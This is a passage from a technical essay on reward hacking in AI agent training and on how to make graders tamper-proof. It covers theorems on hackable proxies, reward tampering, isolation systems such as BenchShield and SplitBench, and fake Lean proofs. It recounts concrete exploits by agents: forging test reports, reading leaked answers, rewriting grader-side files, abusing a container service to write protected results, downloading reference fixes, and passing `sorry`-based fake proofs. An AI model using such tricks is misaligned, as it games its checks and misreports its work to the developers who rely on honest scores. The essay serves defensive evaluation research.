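A definition can also be less strict about which policies it compares. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, such as the agent's behaviour before training, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. By this definition the table's proxy isn't hackable, because the policy that maximises it always finishes the feature. The definition also makes positive results possible, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*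 (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that the proxies its method produces are not hackable in this sense.

Another option is to ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for errors in an agent's model of its environment, by counting a reversal only if both gaps exceed some tolerance ε. One step of its proof works for rewards as well. Suppose that the proxy and the true reward differ by at most *B* for every policy. Then

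```
  [J_true(π) − J_true(π′)]  + [J_proxy(π′) − J_proxy(π)]
= [J_true(π) − J_proxy(π)]  + [J_proxy(π′) − J_true(π′)]   ≤   2B
```

If both gaps on the first line exceed ε, then ε must be less than *B*. A proxy that is nearly right everywhere therefore cannot badly reverse any comparison. This doesn't rule out exploits, since an exploit is a policy for which the proxy is badly wrong. But it means removing the large errors is worthwhile even if small ones remain, which is not apparent from Theorem 1.

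Experimental evidence indicates that the degree of disagreement matters. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so they could calculate exactly which features of a request determined each decision, and hence the true reward for every explanation. Before training, they estimated how often each of several faulty graders would prefer the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half. They then trained the model against these graders while tracking the true reward.

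One grader couldn't distinguish certain related features and had an estimated error rate of 3%. Training against it still raised the true reward from 0.731 to 0.844 in one run and 0.806 in another. Training against an exact grader brought it to 0.838 and 0.905. A different grader checked only whether the features the model cited were enough to determine the decision, and it scored the worse explanation higher 21% of the time. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three mattered. Its score from this grader rose to 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667.

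Both graders rank some explanations differently from the true reward, and Theorem 1 does not distinguish between them. Only the one that rewarded padding made the model worse than before training. In ten replication runs, that grader always did worse than the exact grader, though by varying amounts. All of these results come from one narrow kind of task.

### Effort on what nobody measures

Wang and Huang approach the problem through economics. They start from five axioms:

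1. The quality of the work has several dimensions, *N* in total.
2. The evaluation captures only *K* of them, with *K* < *N*.
3. The agent's division of effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide.
5. An agent with *T* tools faces at least *T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is the fraction of pairs of tools that interact.

They also assume that more effort on a dimension always improves it, with diminishing returns, and that the agent behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities. Let *w*ᵢ be the importance of quality *i* to the designers and *r*ᵢ the reward for it. The agent's weight on that quality is

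```
λ·rᵢ + (1 − λ)·wᵢ     if the evaluation measures it
       (1 − λ)·wᵢ     if it does not
```

Here λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation, rather than the designers' aims, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove from the first four axioms and these assumptions that the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than the designers would want, and usually puts in less. The total value of the work is always below the best possible.

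For example, suppose that passing the tests and being easy to maintain are equally important in a program, but the grader measures only the tests. Let each *w*ᵢ and the reward for passing be 1, and let λ be 0.5. The agent's weights are then 1 for the tests and 0.5 for maintainability. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort put into it, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, or 4 to 1. Out of 100 units, it puts 80 into the tests and 20 into maintainability, while the designers would want 50 in each. The value of the program is √80 + √20 ≈ 13.4 instead of 2√50 ≈ 14.1, a loss of about 5%.

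The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1991 that employees similarly shift effort from work that is hard to measure to work that is easy to measure. Wang and Huang describe their result as an instance of that one. They add that developers can inspect a reward model in a way that employers can't inspect most measures of performance, so developers can calculate in advance which qualities an agent is likely to neglect.

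The conclusion depends mainly on Axioms 2 and 3. Axiom 2 assumes that something valuable goes unmeasured, and the weights in Axiom 3 make the agent care relatively less about it. Because the agent's effort is limited, effort spent on the tests is unavailable for anything else, so the agent neglects what is unmeasured. The argument applies only where Axiom 2 holds. Wang and Huang accept that the axiom can fail under formal verification, where an evaluation might cover every dimension, but they consider such coverage unrealistic for general AI.

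The agent in this model also doesn't alter the grader or copy hidden answers. It does real work on the measured qualities and too little on the others, so the proof is about weak checks. Wang and Huang discuss agents that undermine their own evaluation only as a conjecture, and they mean agents that produce output that is hard to assess, not agents that change the grader's code. Their proofs don't bear on whether engineers can rule out grader tampering.

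Wang and Huang's claim about tools depends on Axiom 5. If every pair of tools interacts (α = 1), an agent with 10 tools has at least 55 dimensions of quality and an agent with 100 tools has at least 5,050. If evaluators can check five dimensions per tool, they cover at most 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and at most 10% with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage approaches zero as the number of tools grows, for any evaluation budget that grows more slowly than the square of that number.

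The proof assumes that each dimension needs its own check and that each check takes some minimum effort. That fairly describes writing tests, but a property that rules out a whole class of errors is valuable because it removes the need for separate checks. A program with 100 functions has 4,950 pairs that might corrupt each other's memory. Nobody writes a test for each pair, and one condition on pointers covers them all. If some of the problems caused by interactions between tools share a common form, such as one tool giving the agent write access to files that the grader relies on, a single restriction could cover those too.

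Wang and Huang also claim that hacking becomes more severe without limit as coverage falls, but this doesn't follow from what they prove. In the same model with many equally important qualities, again with square-root returns, λ = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for each measured quality, the agent loses 5% of the achievable value at 50% coverage. At 1% coverage, it loses only 0.5%, because it divides nearly all its effort as the designers want. The loss does become severe if designers concentrate the whole reward on the few qualities they can measure. With a reward of 100 for each measured quality, it is about 80% at 1% coverage. So the harm depends on both how much goes unmeasured and how the reward is distributed.

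### A growing share of hacks and falling correctness

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) distinguish two easily confused ways that training can go wrong. They consider the common case of a grader that only accepts or rejects, and assume that it accepts every correct answer but also some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. If the grader accepts a fraction *p* of answers, and a share *q* of those are hacks, then the fraction of answers that are correct is *p*(1 − *q*).

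Suppose training raises the share of answers accepted from 40% to 80%, while hacks grow from 10% to 30% of accepted answers. Correct answers increase from 36% to 56% of all answers, so the agent is getting better at the task even though hacks are a growing problem. If acceptance then rises to 90% and hacks to 50% of accepted answers, correct answers fall to 45% of all answers. Only this later stage is reward hacking in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, because the score rises while the true reward falls.

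In an idealised model of training that follows the exact gradient of the reward, Moya and colleagues show that correctness falls precisely when

```
p · (dq/dt)   >   (1 − q) · (dp/dt)
```

The left side is the loss from accepted answers shifting towards hacks, and the right side is the gain from more answers being accepted. Which side is larger can change during training. In a simple simulation, correctness and reward both rose when hacks started at 10% of accepted answers. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. A grader with the same kind of flaw can therefore help or harm, depending on what the agent already tends to do.

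A model can learn to pass its grader's check while getting almost every answer wrong. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, using a grader that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong. After training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. This exploit combines a weak check with a leaked answer. Without the hint, the model would have had to work out the last two digits itself, but training still would not have rewarded it for getting the others right.

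### What the grader cannot know

Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from the record of such a training run, however complete, which accepted answers are wrong. For example, two customers might order the slicing feature and supply identical tests, none of which uses a start or end position with a step. One wants `"abcdef"[1:5:2]` to return `"bd"`, as in Python. The other wants an unusual dialect where a slice with a step always covers the whole string, so the same expression should return `"ace"`. Both customers' training runs can produce the same prompts, answers, rewards and updates. A monitor that sees only this record must give both customers the same verdict on an interpreter that returns `"ace"`, and that verdict will be wrong for one of them.

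The same reasoning limits attempts to correct the training. No adjustment based only on the record is guaranteed to make hacks less common for both customers without making correct answers less common too, and running the same tests more often doesn't change that.

Information from outside the record helped in the digit experiment, where Moya and colleagues audited accepted answers to check whether they were correct and used the results to adjust the training. Correctness on new prompts reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. They limit the impossibility results to guarantees that hold for every definition of correctness compatible with the grader. Knowledge about the task can exclude some of those definitions, and the proofs may then no longer apply.

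A broader argument of this kind covers all reward functions. People can't say in advance how they would judge every possible result, so any reward they write down leaves cases open. Adding a learned model to judge the work, or a monitor to read the agent's reasoning, produces a more complicated reward that is still wrong somewhere. Developers can give the agent as many scores as their compute allows, but human judgements about difficult cases remain scarce. On this view, the basic problem is a lack of information about what people want, and more powerful optimisation will eventually reach the cases where that information is missing.

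This seems right as a claim about the limit, but current practice is far from that limit. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face. Almost anyone, and probably any capable language model, would have labeled breaking into another company's systems unacceptable beforehand. The problem was that the evaluation had no mechanism to apply this knowledge in time.

The argument also leaves out how much easier some missing information is to supply. The single sentence "A report of passing tests must come from the tests" covers every task with a test suite, while the correct value of `"abcdef"[1:5:2]` settles only one case of one task. Missing information is the most serious problem for weak checks, where almost every task needs new information.

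### Removing an exploit from a hackable pair

To see what the theorems leave open, add a fourth choice to the table. The agent can now tamper with the report so that it shows every test passing:

| | Finish | Half | Nothing | Tamper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy reward, tampering works | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Proxy reward, tampering excluded | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If tampering works, an agent can get the full score for worthless work, and the reward gives it no reason to finish the feature instead. If engineers rebuild the grader so that tampered reports earn nothing, the true reward is never below the score, as in the original table, and the exploit is gone.

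But the pair is hackable in both cases. Even after the repair, a policy that finishes the feature 40% of the time and otherwise does nothing scores higher than one that always writes half the feature, though it is worth less. By Theorem 1, some such reversal exists for any non-trivial grader that doesn't reproduce the true ranking of policies. Hackability therefore can't be used to measure the progress from a grader that anyone can fool to one that only withholds partial credit.

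The theorem does show that no general rule can make an imperfect reward agree with the true one on every comparison between policies, unless the rule supplies the complete true ranking. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must limit the available policies, limit the optimisation, or use methods that don't optimise a reward.

A class-eliminating property is a much weaker requirement, because it can leave every disagreement outside its own family of exploits in place. These theorems don't rule out such a property, just as undecidability didn't rule out memory safety, and they are compatible with a grader on which tampering never benefits the agent. They also don't show how to build that grader. The last row of the table assumes that engineers have built one, even though it may have to run code that the agent wrote.

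## Can one rule stop an agent from tampering with its own grade?

The closest analogue of memory safety for graders is a pair of conditions. The agent takes the place of the untrusted code, and the grader and its answers take the place of the memory that code must not reach. Write *x* for the submission, *w* for everything else the agent did or left behind, and *h* for the hidden answers. The integrity condition is that *w* never affects the score:

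```
score(x, w, h) = score(x, w′, h)     for all x, h, w and w′
```

Two runs that end with the same submission then get the same score, even if the agent spent one of them trying to replace the test runner. The secrecy condition is that what the agent sees before it submits doesn't depend on the answers. For every policy π and any two versions of the answers,

```
view(π, h) = view(π, h′)
```

If a run involves chance, the two sides of each equation only need to have the same probabilities. Neither condition is specific to a test runner, a file or a programming language, so together they would cover even routes to the grader that nobody has found yet.

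The integrity condition is too weak, however, if the grader has to run the submission. In the slicing task, the extra test file that prints a pass for every expected test is itself part of the submission. Every run that submits it gets full marks, so the condition holds while the agent's code forges the report. Closing this gap takes a stronger condition, under which the submission can affect the score only through the outputs *y* that it returns for the test inputs:

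```
score = judge(y, h)
```

A printed claim that all tests passed is then just another output, and it doesn't equal `"ace"`.

A rule that keeps the correct answers secret needs an exception for the score, which has to depend on them. An agent that is allowed to retry can learn something about the answers from each score. Suppose a task has 12 yes-or-no questions. If the grader reports only whether all 12 answers are right, finding them by trial and error may take 4,096 attempts. If it marks each question separately, the agent can get them all right on its second attempt.

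Real graders have leaked much more than that. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained agents in 147 environments and found that 60 of the environments returned some form of the reference answer to the agent, mostly through feedback text, attached data or error messages. Those agents didn't need to attack the grader to get the answers, because they received them during normal runs.

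### Removing the motive

An older approach leaves the grader within the agent's reach and tries to give the agent no reason to touch it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies this approach with causal influence diagrams, which draw a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides, and any other arrow means that one thing may affect another. The agent can have a motive to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Even when there is such a path, the diagram alone can't establish that the agent has the motive.

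Their running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function at first pays +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. A user in the grid corrects these values if the agent passes by, and special tiles let the agent change them itself. The agent's action can therefore lead to reward in two ways:

```
action → state of the grid → reward
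action → later reward function → later reward
```

The designers hoped the agent would use only the upper path, but an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent that plans optimally uses both. It sets both values to +1 and then collects everything.

Current-reward-function optimisation, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is meant to cut the lower path. At step *k*, the agent predicts the future states *S*ₜ and evaluates all of them with the reward function Θₖ that it has now, even if the function will have changed by then:

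```
ordinary agent:                     Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)
current-reward-function agent:      Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)
```

Suppose there are two rocks worth 1 each and one diamond worth −1. The agent can earn 2 per step by collecting only the rocks. If it changes the diamond's value to 1, it earns 3 per step under the ordinary sum by collecting all three objects. Under the other sum, the diamond still counts as −1, so the three objects are worth only 1 and the agent gains nothing from the change.

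The motive can return if the agent foresees that it will later follow a different reward function. It then has a reason to preserve its present one, so in the example it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its present function would govern all its later actions. This agent doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and ends up collecting diamonds.

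They show that an agent of this last kind has no motive to influence its reward function if two assumptions hold. The function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions, and the reward must depend only on the state of the world, not on later settings of the function. Privacy fails if, for example, other agents can inspect the function, because the agent might then change it to persuade them to cooperate.

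A reward function can receive false information even if the agent leaves it untouched. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera's images, but this works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs accurately.

These results concern agents that choose actions by applying a reward function to predicted states, which is mostly not how today's coding agents work. Training reinforces whatever preceded a high score, so the practical way to remove the motive for tampering is to ensure that it never raises the score. For instance, engineers can grade every attempt with a copy of the tests made before the agent started, which applies Schmidhuber's idea to the grader instead of the agent. The agent then gains nothing by editing the tests,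 but it could still raise its score by feeding them false results.

Everitt and colleagues preferred to work on agents' motives because they did not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working as agents became more capable. But isolation is what engineers can apply to existing agents, and measurements of how well it works have been available since September 2026.

### From the agent's work to its score

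*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks agent benchmarks for ways an agent could influence its own score. It models an evaluation as a fixed lifecycle: setup, the agent's work, the handoff of the submission, the grading computation, the collection of the score, and the release of logs and feedback. Seven requirements apply during this lifecycle. The violations in this table are hypothetical examples for the slicing task.

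| | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| I1, observation | The agent can't see protected material | The agent reads `"ace"` in the hidden tests |
| I2, authority | The agent can't control anything that belongs to the grader | The agent replaces the test runner |
| I3, handoff | Only declared parts of the agent's work reach the grader | The tests use a compiled interpreter that the agent left in a cache |
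| I4, reward provenance | The score comes from the trusted grading procedure | The system reads the score from a file the agent wrote |
| I5, failure handling | Crashes, timeouts, skipped tests and malformed results never count as success | The tests crash and the grader records a pass |
| I6, release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files reveal nothing protected and carry nothing over | An error message shows the expected values to the next attempt |
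| I7, semantic adequacy | Accepted work means what the benchmark intends | No test uses a start position |

I1 and most of I6 are forms of secrecy, and I2 to I4 are forms of integrity. I1 to I6 can all be checked against a record of events, such as the agent writing to a certain file or the system reading a score from a certain place. Zheng and colleagues wrote these six as invariants of a model in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and used a program to search the model's possible states for violations. They also confirmed that an honest agent could still finish, since a model in which nothing happens would satisfy every invariant. The search shows that the model is sound, but not that a real sandbox behaves like the model.

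BenchShield records I7 as a question for review and doesn't enforce it. An event record can show that the agent submitted a file through the permitted channel, but not what the file should have contained. The agent can use that channel to submit a file that switches off a proof checker or contains answers copied from published labels. BenchShield sends such questions to language models that act as auditors. They can flag a run but can't change the event record, so a mistaken auditor can't erase a violation of I1 to I6.

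Zheng and colleagues assembled 456 agent runs from three public benchmarks and had three annotators review each one. They found reward hacking in 314 runs, or 69%. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success at 76%, after the agent had already done legitimate work. In many exploits, the agent combined several violations, most often by gaining control of something the grader trusted and then using it to supply a false score.

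The 69% doesn't measure how often agents cheat, although Zheng and colleagues say it confirms the scale of the problem. The collection mixes exploits that occurred naturally with others that somebody elicited, and it isn't a random sample. Of its 456 runs, 383 came from checks by the maintainers of one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 3. The other two benchmarks supplied only 73, from a pool of more than 31,000 runs. The collection is still useful for studying how exploits work.

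Zheng and colleagues used it to estimate what six common isolation mechanisms would have prevented, each on its own:

- hiding the grader's files until grading begins
- making the task's files read-only
- running the agent as a user without special privileges
- restricting which requests the agent's programs can make to the operating system
- running the grader in a separate environment
- blocking network access

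The separate environment was by far the most effective mechanism. It would have closed the exploited routes in 82–95% of the affected tasks on each of I1 to I4, and it was the only mechanism that removed any exposure on I3, I4 or I6. Hiding the grader's files achieved most of that improvement on I1, which suggests that most answers leaked because they were stored where the agent worked. Running as an unprivileged user removed about half of the exposure on I1 and I2. Restricting system requests and blocking the network each removed about 2%.

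Those last figures probably understate what the weaker mechanisms contribute in combination. Zheng and colleagues judged whether each mechanism would have blocked the recorded exploit, but did not rerun the agents to see what they would try next. Blocking the network matters more once the answers are no longer on the disk, because agents may then look for them online. After Zarov and colleagues removed the official fixes from the history of one set of coding tasks, the agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the code or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the rest.

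None of the six mechanisms affected I5 or I7. Both concern how the grader interprets a result, and isolation only controls who can reach the grader.

### Treating every failure as a failure

I5 looks easier to repair than I7, because it doesn't depend on the task. A grader fails closed if it gives credit only on positive evidence of success and treats a crash or a missing result as a failure. In SplitBench, Houlamy and colleagues apply this rule to every task. If the program that runs the submission crashes, runs out of time or returns something malformed, the submission fails that case. When they compared SplitBench with the benchmarks' original graders, they found five attempts at one DeepSWE task where the tests had crashed and the original grader had counted them as passed.

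It is hard to decide which failures to blame on the agent. Zarov and colleagues considered stopping grading with an error whenever the jail around a submission failed. They rejected the idea because an agent could disable the jail on purpose and end the session without a grade. That might benefit an agent heading for a low score.

Counting every error as a zero creates the opposite problem in training, because the model then learns from faults it didn't cause. These false zeros can bias training. For instance, if careful solutions take longer to run and slow runs are more likely to hit an overloaded server, training will discourage careful solutions.

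SplitBench counts an error against a submission if it happens inside the environment where the submission runs, which the submission controls. If the surrounding infrastructure fails, the attempt is invalid and gets no verdict. This works only if a submission can't make the infrastructure fail, and in one early conversion it could. The trusted part of the grader used a number reported by the submission to decide how much memory to reserve, so an enormous number could have exhausted the host machine's memory. Houlamy and colleagues now run that part under a memory limit, and a submission that makes it exceed the limit fails.

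There are also tasks in which an error is the correct answer. The slicing tests include `"abcdef"[::0]`, which should produce the message "slice step cannot be 0". An interpreter that returned this message for every expression would pass that test, and a fail-closed grader would be right to accept that one result. This becomes a problem when most of the tests expect an error. In one of Zarov and colleagues' environments, which asked for a graphics driver, 93% of the visible test cases for compiling small graphics programs expected the compilation to fail. The three best submissions scored 0.71 to 0.76, with about 80% of that coming from a compiler that always failed, while the best honest driver scored 0.37.

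Nothing in the grader crashed in that case, and it had positive evidence for every point it gave. The fault was a weak check, which Zarov and colleagues addressed by changing the scoring so that a constant answer scores about zero. A fail-closed rule therefore settles I5, provided engineers can tell the submission's failures from their own. Errors that happen to be correct answers belong under I7.

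### Running the agent's code without trusting it

A separate environment keeps the agent away from the grader, but for most coding tasks the grader must still run code that the agent wrote. Zheng and colleagues examined an exploit that took advantage of this. The task was to write a program that plans movements for a simulated two-legged robot. The submitted program contained a function that would rewrite the robot's model file during grading, making the robot's parts almost weightless and removing the damping from its joints, so that almost any movement would satisfy the physics checks. The agent itself made only innocuous edits to the file it was supposed to write, and the forbidden change would happen when the grader ran the submission.

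SplitBench, which Houlamy and colleagues published in November 2026, addresses this with two separations. One is between the agent and the tests, and the other is between running the tests and judging the results. In the slicing task, it works as follows:

1. The agent works in its own environment, which contains the ABS interpreter but not the hidden tests.
2. When the agent has finished, SplitBench stops that environment and compares the files with the originals. The changed files in the interpreter's repository become the submission. Test files, compiled leftovers and anything outside the repository stay behind.
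3. SplitBench copies the submission onto a fresh copy of the original environment and builds the interpreter there.
4. The oracle, a trusted program outside this evaluation environment, sends in a list of expressions such as `"abcdef"[::2]`, without the expected values.
5. A small program called the adapter runs the interpreter on each expression and sends back whatever comes out.
6. SplitBench checks that the reply has the declared form and size, and the oracle compares each value with the expected one.

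Many graders with a separate environment run the whole test there, including the comparison with `"ace"`. The submission's code then runs alongside the expected answers and the report, so it can read the answers or rewrite the report. Engineers have to run the code, because that is the only general way to find out what an interpreter does with an expression. They can only move everything worth attacking out of its reach. A task that asks for the best move in a chess position doesn't need the extra separation, because the oracle can just read the move from a file.

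Houlamy and colleagues assume the submission has taken over the entire evaluation environment, including the adapter. It can send back any reply, but only a reply with the right values passes, and those values have never been in the environment. This is the stronger integrity condition, with the adapter's reply as *y*. Integrity then depends on secrecy, because a submission that already has the answers can return them.

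SplitBench runs each case, which is a single test or a group of tests run together, in an evaluation environment with no network access, and destroys that environment afterwards. This also prevents one case from interfering with another. For example, one Terminal-Bench task requires a program that works both as Python and as C. The original tests ran the Python version and then the compiled C version in the same environment, so the Python code could replace the C program with one that printed the expected answer. SplitBench runs the two versions in separate environments.

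Zarov and colleagues came to some of the same rules while training agents. They keep reference answers on a server outside the agent's environment, and they do not run submissions on that server because this would put the agent's code next to the answers. But their hidden tests enter the agent's environment at grading time, so the separation is less complete than in SplitBench.

### How well it worked

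Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents convert two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE. The agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks, at a median cost of about $10 each. To check whether the new graders matched the old ones, the researchers ran two language-model agents on the tasks and graded the resulting files with both the old and new graders. The graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In twelve of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed the tests or added tests of its own that didn't compile. SplitBench ignored those files, while the original grader used them. Five more disagreements came from the crashed tests, and the last came from a submission that behaved differently from one run to the next.

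The converting agents also prepared 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none. The 230 acceptances are evidence of flaws in the original graders, but the lack of any under SplitBench is weaker evidence that it resists attacks, because Houlamy and colleagues included only conversions that had rejected all of their prepared attacks.

In a later, better test, Claude Opus 5.5 attacked each converted task once. In the worst case considered, the attacker could read all the grading code, including the oracle's, but not the hidden answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 12 of the 180 attempts. SplitBench rejected 126 of the other 168 (75%), and none of the 42 that passed exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself.

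Most of the successful attacks, 33 of the 42, exploited tests that were already too weak. One task was to rewrite a COBOL program in Python, and the attacker submitted a Python program that compiled and ran the original COBOL. Another was to recover and merge lost work in a repository. The tests checked only two files, so the attacker copied those files from a folder in the environment without merging anything.

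Five attacks used answers that were already public, which the attacker remembered from training or found online. Secrecy as the equation defines it doesn't prevent this, because it covers what the agent sees during the attempt, not what the model already knew. Zarov and colleagues suspect the same effect in an environment for betting on past cricket matches, where their agents won 61.8% of their bets while the market's odds implied 57.5%.

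One attack on the chess task succeeded because the attacker read the expected answer in a comment in the oracle's code.

In the remaining three, the submission took over the adapter and produced correct values in a way the task hadn't asked for. For example, when asked to add statistics over a moving window of data to a software library, one submission passed the calculations to a different library that already had the feature. Every value that reached the oracle was right, so no condition on outputs could have caught it.

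The attacks left the isolation largely untested. Houlamy and colleagues told the attacker not to try to escape its container or attack the network controls, because the model's safeguards would otherwise have stopped it. They examined those components by reading the code instead. The rule works only if the isolation does, and their design assumes that the agent can't escape the container. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models involved in that incident got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet.

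Isolation can also fail without a software bug. In one run in the BenchShield collection, an agent lacked permission to write to the folder for graded results. It found that the service managing its container accepted requests from inside the container, and it used the service to write to the folder. A later check rejected the result, but no file in the task mentioned the service, and every benchmark on the same setup would have had the same weakness. The service resembles `/proc/self/mem`, the file through which a safe Rust program can bypass its compiler's checks.

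### Against the five tests

The conditions don't depend on what a task is for, but applying them takes separate work for each task. Someone must declare which files make up the submission and which values are hidden, then write an adapter and an oracle. For the slicing task, that took about 560 lines of code. The reviewing agents found security problems in 67 of the 180 conversions before approving them, and still missed the comment in the chess task. SplitBench adds new trusted code with every task, whereas Rust's designers wrote one compiler for all programs. Each piece of code is small and follows a common pattern, but mistakes in it are the most likely way for the guarantee to fail on a given task.

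As with memory safety, engineers can't tell from a single run that integrity has failed, but they can enforce simpler local conditions. They can see, as it happens, when the agent writes to one of the grader's files or when a score comes from an untrusted source. SplitBench goes further and makes many violations irrelevant, since it doesn't have to detect that a submission has taken over the evaluation environment.

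SplitBench has interfered only modestly with legitimate work so far. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 121 and 120 tasks in two runs with the original graders, and 118 and 125 with SplitBench. GPT 6.1 Sol passed 142 both times with the original graders, and 140 and 134 with SplitBench. Of the 22 tasks that did not convert, eight failed for incidental reasons such as size. The other 14, about 7% of all the tasks, conflicted with the design. Some required a running server or changes to protected parts of the system, but SplitBench carries over only files. Four set a speed target, which SplitBench can't judge because the submission controls the environment where it would be timed.

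In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, SplitBench also compromises by accepting the test runner's own report for regression tests, which check that existing features still work. Houlamy and colleagues judged that converting thousands of these tests would add little. A submission can forge those reports, so it could add slicing correctly but break something else in the interpreter and hide the damage.

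The evidence of protection against an adaptive adversary is good but limited. None of the 168 completed worst-case attacks got through a flaw in SplitBench itself, but the true rate of such breaches could still be as high as about 1.8%. Each task also faced only one worst-case attempt, while training involves far more. A flaw that one attempt in 10,000 would exploit would probably not have appeared in this experiment, but an agent would exploit it about 100 times in a million training attempts, and each success would make the next more likely. An agent in training may also attack the container, which this attacker was told to leave alone.

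The most direct evidence of how many real exploits the rule covers comes from a smaller experiment in which the same attacker worked against the original graders. Safeguards intervened in most attempts, but 71 of the 96 that finished passed without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 submissions, or 77%, which is comparable to the share of memory errors among vulnerabilities at the large software vendors. The mix may differ for agents that nobody has told to cheat, and Zheng and colleagues regard failures of I7 as the largest class of real reward hacking. The 16 submissions that passed both graders relied on weak tests or public answers. Rejecting them would take stricter tests or unpublished answers, which isolation does not provide.

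## Does a machine-checked specification close the gap?

The strictest test of the slicing task would cover every string, start, end and step. No list of inputs can do that, but a formal specification can. A formal specification states what a program or proof must satisfy, in a language that a computer can check. The agent must supply enough reasoning to show that its work meets the specification, and the grader accepts the work only if that reasoning is valid.

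Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A user states a theorem and proves it using tactics, which are programs that search for the steps. Lean turns the result into an expression that spells out every step, and a small component called the kernel checks each one against fixed rules of logic. A buggy tactic can produce an invalid proof, but the kernel should reject it.

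Dafny is closer to an ordinary programming language. A programmer states conditions on the inputs in `requires` clauses (preconditions) and conditions on the result in `ensures` clauses (postconditions). Dafny translates the program and its clauses into logical formulas, and an automatic solver tries to prove that every permitted input leads to a permitted result. The solver sometimes fails to verify a correct program, and the programmer then has to add intermediate facts to help it.

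Like Rust's compiler, both systems are conservative checkers, so a correct program without an adequate proof gets no credit. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues does not rule out this kind of one-sided grader. Such a grader never accepts work that fails the specification, but how well this prevents reward exploits depends largely on whether the specification is the task itself or someone's translation of it.

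### When the theorem is the task

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a post by the security company Trail of Bits about a fake proof of the theorem, gives the length of Anthropic's real proof as 13 million lines of Lean. An agent asked to prove this theorem can't exploit a gap between the specification and what people want, because they want only a valid proof of the statement. Copying a leaked proof would spoil a test of the agent's ability, but the proof would still be valid. The agent could therefore exploit only the checker or the way the grader uses it.

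DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its theorem-proving model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had exploited a fault of this kind in Lean. Lean lets a user write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. It then accepts the theorem provisionally, prints a warning, and records that the theorem depends on `sorryAx`, an axiom that can stand in for a proof of anything. A typical grader compiles the submission and looks for `sorry`. In Lean 4.9.0, however, a tactic called `apply?` could leave a gap in a proof without triggering the usual warning.

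Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how much the fault inflates scores. They ran the model on PutnamBench, a set of 659 university competition problems, both with independent attempts and with a search that used Lean's verdicts to decide which ideas to pursue. Lean has a command, `#print axioms`, that lists every axiom a finished theorem depends on. They ran it on every proof that compiled and discarded those that depended on `sorryAx`:

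| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

At the larger budget, more than 40% of the apparent solutions were fake with either method. Two other models produced no fake proofs under the same audit, so the behavior seems specific to this model. The trick still worked in Lean 4.15.0, which Vamshi and Yang used.

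The audit is better than a search for the word `sorry` because it examines the finished theorem, not the text that produced it. Ordinary Lean proofs need at most three standard axioms, so a grader can allow those and reject everything else without knowing what trick lies behind it. Trail of Bits' fake proof used a disagreement between two versions of Lean's own function for cutting a piece out of a string. For a slice at an enormous position, the logical definition gave the empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole original string. Together they "proved" that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and anything follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The editor showed its usual marks of success, but the axiom list contained a fourth entry, which recorded that the proof relied on compiled code. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* gives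 the axiom for compiled code a different name, so a grader that rejected only that name would have missed this one.

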